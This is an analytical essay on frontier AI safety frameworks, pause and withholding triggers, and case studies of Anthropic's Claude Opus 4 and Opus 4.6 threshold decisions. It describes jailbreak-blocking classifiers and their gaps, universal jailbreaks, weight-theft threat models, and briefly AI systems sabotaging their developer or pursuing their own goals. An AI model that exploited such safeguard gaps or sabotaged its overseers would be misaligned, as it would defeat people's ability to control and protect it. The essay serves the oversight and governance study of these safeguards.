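# What Would Count as a Frontier AI Developer Honouring a Pause or Withholding Trigger

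## What a pause or withholding trigger is, and what can happen when one is reached

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and says what it will do if a model has them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Much of the content concerns safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Some frameworks also contain stronger promises. A pause trigger commits the developer to stop some or all training or other development if a model reaches a stated level of capability. A withholding trigger commits the developer not to release the model, or not to use it internally, until stated conditions are met.

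During 2025 and 2026, several models approached or reached the levels named in these promises. The developers seldom simply obeyed or broke their own rules, so judging what they did requires reading their promises fairly closely.

### The if-then idea

By 2023 developers had started to run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design a biological weapon. ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release and concluded that the versions it saw lacked the capabilities in question. Nobody had settled what a developer should do if an evaluation did find a dangerous capability. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed this question. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should run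 such evaluations and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level (ASL). It removed the pause commitment in 2026. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) introduced a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, calling it "a living document". Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta had a framework by early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these documents. Twelve policies include terms for updating the policy, and eight include conditions for halting development plans. The eight are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

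All of these documents set conditional rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or wait until it does. Alaga and Schuett contrasted this with a general moratorium on frontier development, which would apply regardless of test results. The conditional form was also politically attractive, because people who disagreed about how near the danger was could still agree on what would justify stopping, and a developer that doubted the danger gave up nothing until there was evidence of it.

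From the start, critics of the early policies complained that developers had said little about what a pause would look like or how it would end. They also objected that a developer could carry on until somebody showed that a model was dangerous, rather than having to show that the next model was safe. The scheme also works only if someone notices that a trigger has been reached and is willing to report it. That responsibility usually falls to the developer, which stands to lose by reporting it.

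### The parts of a trigger

Developers revise the documents that set out their triggers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, the fourth since May 2024, so a model may well begin training under one version and be released under another. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the highest threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it as models approached or reached that threshold. A developer can also have more than one relevant document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anyone judging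 a developer's conduct first has to establish which document is relevant and which date to judge by. An announced rewrite does not replace the old text until the developer publishes it.

The threshold is the level of capability that triggers the rule. OpenAI has two thresholds. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Critical" covers capabilities that open a qualitatively new route to such harm with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and a model reaches the one for cyber attacks when it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute"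 to a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Two people could apply any of these phrases to the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions.

A numerical trigger is of limited help if it can be confirmed only after the model has had the effect in question. One of OpenAI's indicators for Critical self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is unusually precise, but by the time anyone could confirm it, the model would have been speeding up research for those months. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated AI research has the same drawback, because it describes a model that has already accelerated progress.

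Someone must then make a determination, the formal decision on whether a model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the results of automated tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI sets pass marks for the tests in advance and calls them indicative thresholds. A score above the mark is not enough by itself, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make the determination. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A commentary on the latest version of its framework,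 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The criticism also largely applies to OpenAI and Meta, which mostly bring in outside experts at their own discretion.

In practice, a determination that a model has reached a threshold sets off the required response, so a dangerous model that nobody has assessed may not lead to any response. In a footnote, Google DeepMind allows itself to skip the full assessment before a low-risk external deployment, such as to a few trusted testers, if its governance function would accept the remaining risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold.

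The required responses differ a good deal in what they forbid.

| Developer and threshold | What the developer must not do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and cyber) | Deploy the model externally; for cyber, also deploy it internally on a large scale | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop the model further | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
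| Google DeepMind, misuse levels | Release the model outside Google | The governance function accepts the remaining risk, with a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, AI research levels | Release the model outside Google or put it to high-risk internal uses | The governance function accepts the remaining risk, with a safety case |
| Meta, High | Deploy the model | Validated mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
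| Meta, Critical | Deploy the model or develop it further | For deployment, as at High; for development, catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

Only OpenAI's text contains an outright instruction to "halt further development", and only at its Critical threshold. Its High threshold is a withholding trigger, and Google DeepMind's levels are mainly withholding triggers too. For misuse, Google DeepMind states that deployment safeguards are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google DeepMind may therefore keep training a model that could greatly help cyber attackers, and Google's own staff may keep using it. A security condition does apply to further development, but Google DeepMind can meet it by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better.

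In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". In version 2, Meta undertakes to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. The newer wording is logically no weaker, since a developer that may proceed only under a condition must stop when the condition fails. But the commitment no longer uses the word "stop", and it now depends on a decision about what is acceptable.

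An exit condition states what must be true before a pause or withholding may end. Meta has written two for the Critical level. Its table of thresholds requires acceptable risk, while the explanation that follows allows development to continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". A developer could meet the looser condition and fail the stricter one. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, and leaves that level to judgement. Measurable exit conditions are rare. Meta offers one as an illustration for biological weapons, where a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test named BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time against each attack in a typical set of attempts to get round its refusals.

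Finally, a trigger may have an escape clause. OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind has no separate clause, but it routinely considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable, reasoning that one more similar model adds little danger. The effect may be much the same, but an outsider could see OpenAI use its clause and might never learn that Google DeepMind had relied on the comparison.

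### What "pause" can cover

Training a large model takes several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from very large collections of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A developer can stop either stage and continue the other, or stop one training run while others continue. It can also stop all training and still evaluate the model, have its engineers use it to write code, or sell it.

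Alaga and Schuett gave an early and demanding definition of a pause, with four parts. After a model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations, its developer should stop developing it and similar models, which means halting current training runs, delaying scheduled ones, and suspending fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The developer should not deploy the model, and it should restrict access to similar models already on the market. It should also stop publishing related research, so that others cannot quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether the developer should stop doing that research, and they left open how to measure similarity between models.

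That omission matters because a developer could pause work on one model without slowing down overall. Google DeepMind treats different versions as one model if their capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Under a definition like that, a developer could stop all work on the model that reached a threshold and start a new run the next day with better training methods and more computing power.

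A complete stop has the opposite problem, because it also halts the work needed to make the model safe. Alaga and Schuett wanted fine-tuning to stop during a pause, yet they also listed it among the ways to make the model safe enough for the pause to end. Similarly, a developer cannot show that its safeguards work without running the model, and running a dangerous model is part of the risk. Any workable pause therefore needs an exception for safety work, but the exception needs limits, because much of the training that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

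A company can truthfully be said to have paused training while some of its training continues, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back its largest planned run, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for stronger security. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

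"Release" also covers several things. Meta distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment (the last reaches only a percentage of a product's users) from closed release, in which the company keeps the weights, and open release, in which anyone can download them. A promise not to "deploy" may rule out all of these or only closed and open release, depending on the company's definition, which few outsiders will have read.

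### Between obeying and breaking

A developer whose model seems to have reached a threshold can do more than comply with the trigger or defy it. Each option affects a different part of the trigger.

A developer whose model scores above the threshold can dispute the evidence. It may argue that the test was too easy, that the model had seen the answers in training, or that skilled people still outperform the model at the tasks that matter. Such arguments are often right. Benchmarks are crude, and *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats expert analysis of the results as a normal part of an assessment. But a developer has more incentive to look for flaws in a test when the score is above the threshold than when it is below.

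A company can accept the evidence but reinterpret the trigger's wording. For example, it might agree that a model speeds up its research but deny that the speed-up is "substantial". The dispute is then about what the company meant by that word, and outsiders can join it more easily than a dispute about unpublished test results.

A developer can also change the rule. Some changes don't require rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels as an early warning. When a model reaches one, the response may include moving the alert threshold, provided the risk is acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. Other changes require a new version of the framework. Every framework allows for revision, which may improve a badly drafted rule. Timing is the best guide to why a developer changed a rule. If it revises a threshold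 a year before any model comes near it, it has probably learned something, but the same revision in the week of a launch looks like an exemption.

A developer acting as a precaution applies the safeguards, or stops some of the work, without determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI commits to begin work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. Meta goes further for cyber capabilities. If a model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category of a simple hacking test, given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back that deployment until harder tests are complete. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced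 the formal determination on 1 September. Acting early is generally to a developer's credit, but if no determination follows, the developer can choose which parts of the required response to adopt and drop them later without meeting an exit condition.

A developer may also pause partly, in any of the ways already described, release the model with added safeguards, or limit it to selected partners or its own staff. Whether release with safeguards counts as compliance depends on the trigger. It complies with a withholding trigger if the safeguards are adequate, so the only dispute is whether they are. Under a pause trigger, safeguards may be a condition for resuming development, and a release is little evidence of whether the developer ever stopped. For limited release, OpenAI accepts trust-based access as a possible safeguard, on the grounds that vetted users are unlikely to misuse the model,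 and Meta commits to considering special access for defenders, such as major software providers. Limiting release addresses the risk of public misuse fairly well, but if the concern is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, internal use may be the most dangerous use.

### Three standards of honouring

Whether any of these responses honours a trigger depends on the standard one applies. Under the most literal standard, a developer honours a trigger if it does what the version in force required, as that version defined its terms. This standard is the easiest to apply consistently, and it suits formal disputes. It is the strictest in form but often not in effect, because the developer wrote the text. If the rule is to release a model only after finding the risk acceptable, then a release that follows such a finding complies, however poor the finding was. The developer could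 break a rule like that only by skipping the procedure, and outsiders would rarely see that happen.

A second standard is whether the developer's response served the trigger's evident purpose. Developers often record their reasons, which makes that purpose easier to judge. OpenAI, for example, describes the harm it is worried about beside each threshold, so one can ask whether its response reduced that harm. This standard can sometimes favour the developer. If a trigger required a total halt, a company that continued safety training would violate its wording but might serve its purpose better than a company that left the model untouched.

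The third standard is what the developer led people to expect through interviews, testimony, launch announcements, and the framework's opening summary and detailed rules. Employees, customers and legislators may have relied on those statements without reading the definitions. Expectations are harder to determine than the wording of a framework, and they vary with the audience. Developers also hedge them. Google DeepMind, for example, warns that it may change its approach over time, so someone who has read that warning can hardly claim the company promised never to change the rules. They can still object if the company told the public one thing while its framework permitted another.

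Suppose an invented developer, Kestrel, promises not to deploy a model with advanced hacking capability until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. Its framework defines deployment as release to customers. When a new model reaches the threshold, Kestrel doesn't sell access to it, but gives the untested model to 9,000 contractors, many of whom work in customers' offices and run whatever the customers ask for. Kestrel has followed the framework's wording, since no customer has an account, but it has defeated the rule's purpose, because customers can now use an untested model through the contractors' logins. If Kestrel's chief executive had also told a newspaper that nobody outside the research team would use such a model before the tests, the company would have failed the third standard too, even though it had followed the framework's wording.

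## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: applying safeguards without finding the threshold crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under protections it had never applied to a released model before. It had designed them for models that could help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction, but said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do so. Anthropic announced the protections on 22 May, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Eight days earlier, it had narrowed one of the security requirements they had to meet.

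### What the policy required

The launch fell under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic called the relevant threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The appendix is worded more loosely, so that significant help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon is enough. The baseline is what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

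To keep a new model under its ordinary protections, ASL-2, Anthropic required itself to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements in prompting and tools. It had to map the likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how results would change before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying the ASL-3 standards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

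The trigger was met because Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. It did not require a finding that the model was dangerous. For this threshold at least, that answers the old complaint that a developer could carry on until somebody proved a model dangerous.

The required response combined withholding with a possible pause. If the ASL-3 standards were not ready, Anthropic had to adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance, or withdraw the model and delete its weights. It also promised not to train models of comparable or greater capability until the security standard was in place. That standard applied to storing a model as well as releasing it, so the obligation could begin well before launch.

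### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Before it had results for its next most advanced model, it decided to give that model the stronger ASL-3 protections whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from their use.

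Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, which stand in for weapons work that nobody can safely test directly. Anthropic reported stronger performance on tasks about acquiring viruses, more concerning behaviour when experts probed the model for dangerous help, and better use of tools in multi-step work. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold. In a TIME interview quoted in Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said of synthesising something like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

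These findings are good evidence that Opus 4 was more dangerous than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that it crossed CBRN-3, because that threshold compares a novice using the model with a novice using the internet of 2023. A model can improve on every proxy task and still leave a novice unable to complete the laboratory work. After consulting outside biosecurity specialists, Anthropic described this work as skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with at least one bottleneck step. It concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, and it was still evaluating whether the model had crossed CBRN-3.

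In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic described the decision in two ways that do not quite fit together. It wrote that it was required to apply the higher standard if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, but a little later wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". If the first description is right, the trigger had been met and Anthropic did what it had promised, but if the second is right, it applied the safeguards voluntarily.

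The wording of the policy favours the first account. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic could release a model of unknown status only by treating it as though it had passed. It could have finished its evaluation and launched Opus 4 later, but the policy did not allow a launch under ASL-2 in the meantime. The "precautionary" step was therefore a condition of launching in May. Anthropic did choose to prepare the safeguards early, so they were ready when the model was.

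### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights.

| ASL-3 criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment: threat modelling | Map the main ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity experts; details withheld |
| Deployment: defence in depth | Build layers that catch what earlier layers miss | Classifiers on inputs and outputs, later review of traffic, a bug bounty |
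| Deployment: red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently | Attack exercises during development and before release |
| Deployment: rapid remediation | Find and fix breaches promptly | Retraining of classifiers within days to weeks |
| Deployment: monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and review it | Monitoring of traffic, and of public forums and black markets |
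| Deployment: trusted users | Set criteria for giving some users looser safeguards | Vetting of organisations, with continued monitoring |
| Security: threat modelling | Identify attackers, assets and routes of attack | Six routes, from stolen laptops to compromised suppliers |
| Security: frameworks | Control access, secure software and hardware, watch for intruders, put roughly 5–10% of staff on security | More than 100 new controls; 5.2% of staff |
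| Security: audits | Plan independent checks of the programme | Outside audits and simulated attacks |
| Both: third-party environments | Meet the criteria on partners' systems too | Equivalent controls required of partners |

Most of these criteria call for a persuasive case without setting a numerical threshold, so much depended on how Anthropic interpreted them. The deployment standard's overall aim was to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that other reasonable interpretations would require wider coverage or more certainty.

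Its argument depended on how much help a novice would need. Anthropic expected an attacker to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, and therefore to need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's protections across a whole subject. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor the conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic had tested an earlier set in a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

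That impressive result came from a different system. The classifiers guarding Opus 4 were smaller, Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms, and at first they covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds in CBRN-3. In tests closer to the launch, the release version blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. Even so, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak might be available on as many as one day in five. Safeguards with such gaps would still seriously hinder an attacker who needs months of steady advice, but they would be much less of an obstacle to someone who could get a usable plan in an afternoon. Anthropic admitted it had no confident view on whether anyone could do that.

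### The change to the insider footnote

The dispute over whether Anthropic had lowered its security standard concerns a footnote about insiders. The rest of the standard did not change between the two versions, and "internal employees" stayed on the list of attackers against whom Anthropic had to protect the weights. The footnote attached to those words changed as follows.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
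|---|---|---|
| Insider risk to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Sophisticated insiders, and state-compromised insiders |
| Definition of a basic insider | None | Someone without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Someone who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access |

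In version 2.1, Anthropic had excluded only people who were both highly sophisticated and working under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded people who met either description, and "sophisticated" now depended on access rather than skill. Even a careless junior engineer counted as sophisticated if they could request an hour's access to the relevant systems, while a gifted hacker without such access counted as basic. Anthropic had just introduced a rule that anyone needing the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, after which access expires. That is a sensible control on the same people the new footnote excluded, but Anthropic did not publish how many of them there were.

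In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called the change "a minor revision". It gave a fuller explanation in the changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 is that large numbers of users get an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the model add little risk. ASL-3 security also applied at another threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the danger there is mainly that AI systems sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

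The argument about weapons has some force, since a model that an employee steals for private use can help far fewer people build weapons than a jailbreak posted online. But a thief can also publish what they steal. In its activation report, Anthropic warned that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its threat model depended. If theft hardly matters at CBRN-3, it is also unclear why the threshold called for a demanding security standard.

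### Honoured early, or lowered to fit

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the protections but objected to how Anthropic had introduced them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". The charge has several parts, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

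The change was certainly late and, judging by the two footnotes, it lowered the standard. It was only partly quiet, because Anthropic published the new version with a marked-up comparison. But a reader who stopped at "minor revision" would not have learned that the excluded group now included anyone able to request access.

The claim about motive is harder to test. The timing supports it, and so does the activation report, which measured Anthropic's security against version 2.2 and left open whether the same controls would have satisfied version 2.1. But the company may have met the older standard through interim measures. Its policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve such measures and share the plan only with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

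The published documents do not give the date on which Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, which would settle much of this. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the older footnote applied from then until 14 May, and the company needed controls against "most insider risk" or an equivalent stopgap. If it reached the conclusion afterwards, version 2.1 never governed Opus 4 at ASL-3, but Anthropic had changed the rule before finishing the evaluation that would invoke it.

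The footnote mattered for more than Anthropic's own staff. In November 2025, Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude's weights in their data centres, and that Anthropic's policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if an executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment without exception. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May change had put such attacks out of scope, because people with authorised access at a partner company are insiders too.

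Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Neither suggests that Anthropic meant executives at another firm. Karnofsky's case is stronger on the policy's purpose, since the danger he had in mind at this level of capability was a terrorist or a small group, and a cloud company stealing a competitor's model would do little to help them. He accepted that his reading might be idiosyncratic and said he would press for clearer wording in the next version.

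Whether Anthropic honoured the trigger therefore depends on the standard. It probably complied with the wording of version 2.2, if one accepts its reading of "robust". The response also served the trigger's main purpose, because the classifiers addressed the route to harm that Anthropic thought most likely, while the narrowed footnote weakened protection against a route it thought less likely. Anthropic did less well by the standard of what people had been led to expect. Its announcement described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", and few readers would have guessed that this excluded an engineer with access to the weights, although the activation report stated the exclusion openly.

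### Acting without a determination

Precautionary action has an advantage over waiting for proof, because dangerous-capability tests are slow and hard to interpret near a threshold. Anthropic did not have to settle what the test results meant before it applied safeguards, and users got a better-protected model in May 2025 than if the company had released it under ASL-2 while still deciding whether it had crossed the threshold.

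The drawback is that nobody can say whether the trigger fired. If the trigger was crossing CBRN-3, Anthropic itself did not know whether it had fired. If the trigger was failing to rule out CBRN-3, Anthropic's statements suggest that it fired, but the company also called its action precautionary and its evaluation unfinished. A forecasting question on whether Claude had "reached ASL-3" by June 2025 could reasonably resolve either way.

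Other promises also depend on whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had not determined. Anthropic undertook to notify the US government if a model "requires" more than ASL-2, and it is unclear whether a model that might require more counts. In 2023 it had also committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Lovely accused it of releasing Opus 4 without having done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but version 2.2 left the ASL-4 safeguards themselves to a future update. Lovely's charge of breach fails because Anthropic had expressly dropped the 2023 commitment in version 2.1, seven weeks before the launch. One reader of Lovely's article asked whether the original promise would have fallen due at all, since Anthropic had only treated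 the model as if it had reached ASL-3. That question cannot be answered without a determination of whether the model had reached it.

It is also uncertain when Anthropic could lift the safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic could return a model to ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. A model just short of CBRN-3 would meet the condition in the announcement but not the one in the policy.

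## Claude Opus 4.6 and the automated-research threshold: ruling a threshold out by judgement

With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it was similarly unsure whether a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached its threshold for automating AI research, but this time it decided that the model had not. The model had passed most of the tests meant to show that it fell short, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

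### The threshold and its tests

The rule came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had also governed Opus 4. A model reached the threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic feared that such models could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. The threshold required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explains how the company has made those risks acceptable. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, into one. It required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states.

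Anthropic could not test directly whether a model could do a researcher's whole job, so it used shorter tasks that any competent researcher should manage. A model that failed them could not replace the researcher, so failure would rule the threshold out. Once a model passes, the tests can no longer rule it out, but they cannot show that the model has reached the threshold either, because the job also involves running loosely defined projects for weeks and noticing when a plan has gone wrong.

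The table gives the cut-offs and results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, along with the scores Anthropic reported in April for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×; 427× with an experimental scaffold | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 52× |
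| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

With a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best result on the first test, so the standard set-up had understated its ability. It missed the cut-off on two tasks that Anthropic estimated would take an expert 40 hours. It also fell just short on an easier test of fixing software bugs, solving an average of 21.2 of 45 problems against a cut-off of 22.5, even though Anthropic already treated the level of ability behind that test as reached. The scores were evidently only a loose measure of the underlying abilities.

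Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer helped rule out the threshold, and it expected to stop using them. It based its determination mainly on what its staff thought.

### The staff survey

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. But elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic gave the result as 0 of 16.

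The difference came from Anthropic's follow-up conversations with all five people who had given the higher answers. Several had contradicted themselves, for instance by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first under the policy it adopted later that month, repeated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was therefore fifteen people below 50% and one without a direct answer. When METR (2026)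 announced the review on 8 May, it published two versions, one of which accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The missing answer matters less than the limited options the other fifteen people had. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 2% and at 45% had to give the same answer. METR called this a significant issue and suggested adding an option for less than 1%. It also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers, because the form was described as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4" and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, METR doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

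Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against ruling the threshold out. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its technical work. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. The change is defensible because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems.

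Anthropic's evidence from actual work was more persuasive. Staff reported that, with some help, the model sometimes finished a week of junior work in under a day, but it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. Internal usage data included many real tasks that the model failed and that a new researcher would have found straightforward. A model with that record cannot "fully automate" the job. But Anthropic gave no figure for these failures beyond "a significant number".

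### Three verdicts and the burden of proof

The evidence fits better with the view that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. The scores above the cut-offs and the five employees who first gave the higher answers support the view that it had, but this is the weakest reading, since the word "fully" excludes a model that needs regular supervision. METR agreed with a closely related conclusion, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. But it relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

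The evidence also supports a third verdict, that nobody could rule the threshold out. Anthropic described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and did not know how far the model was from the threshold.

The burden of proof can decide whether a developer must act, even when everyone agrees on how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a careful assessor puts that chance at 15%. If the developer must act only when a crossing is proven, or more likely than not, it can carry on. If it must act unless it has strong evidence that the model is below the threshold, it may well have to act at 15%.

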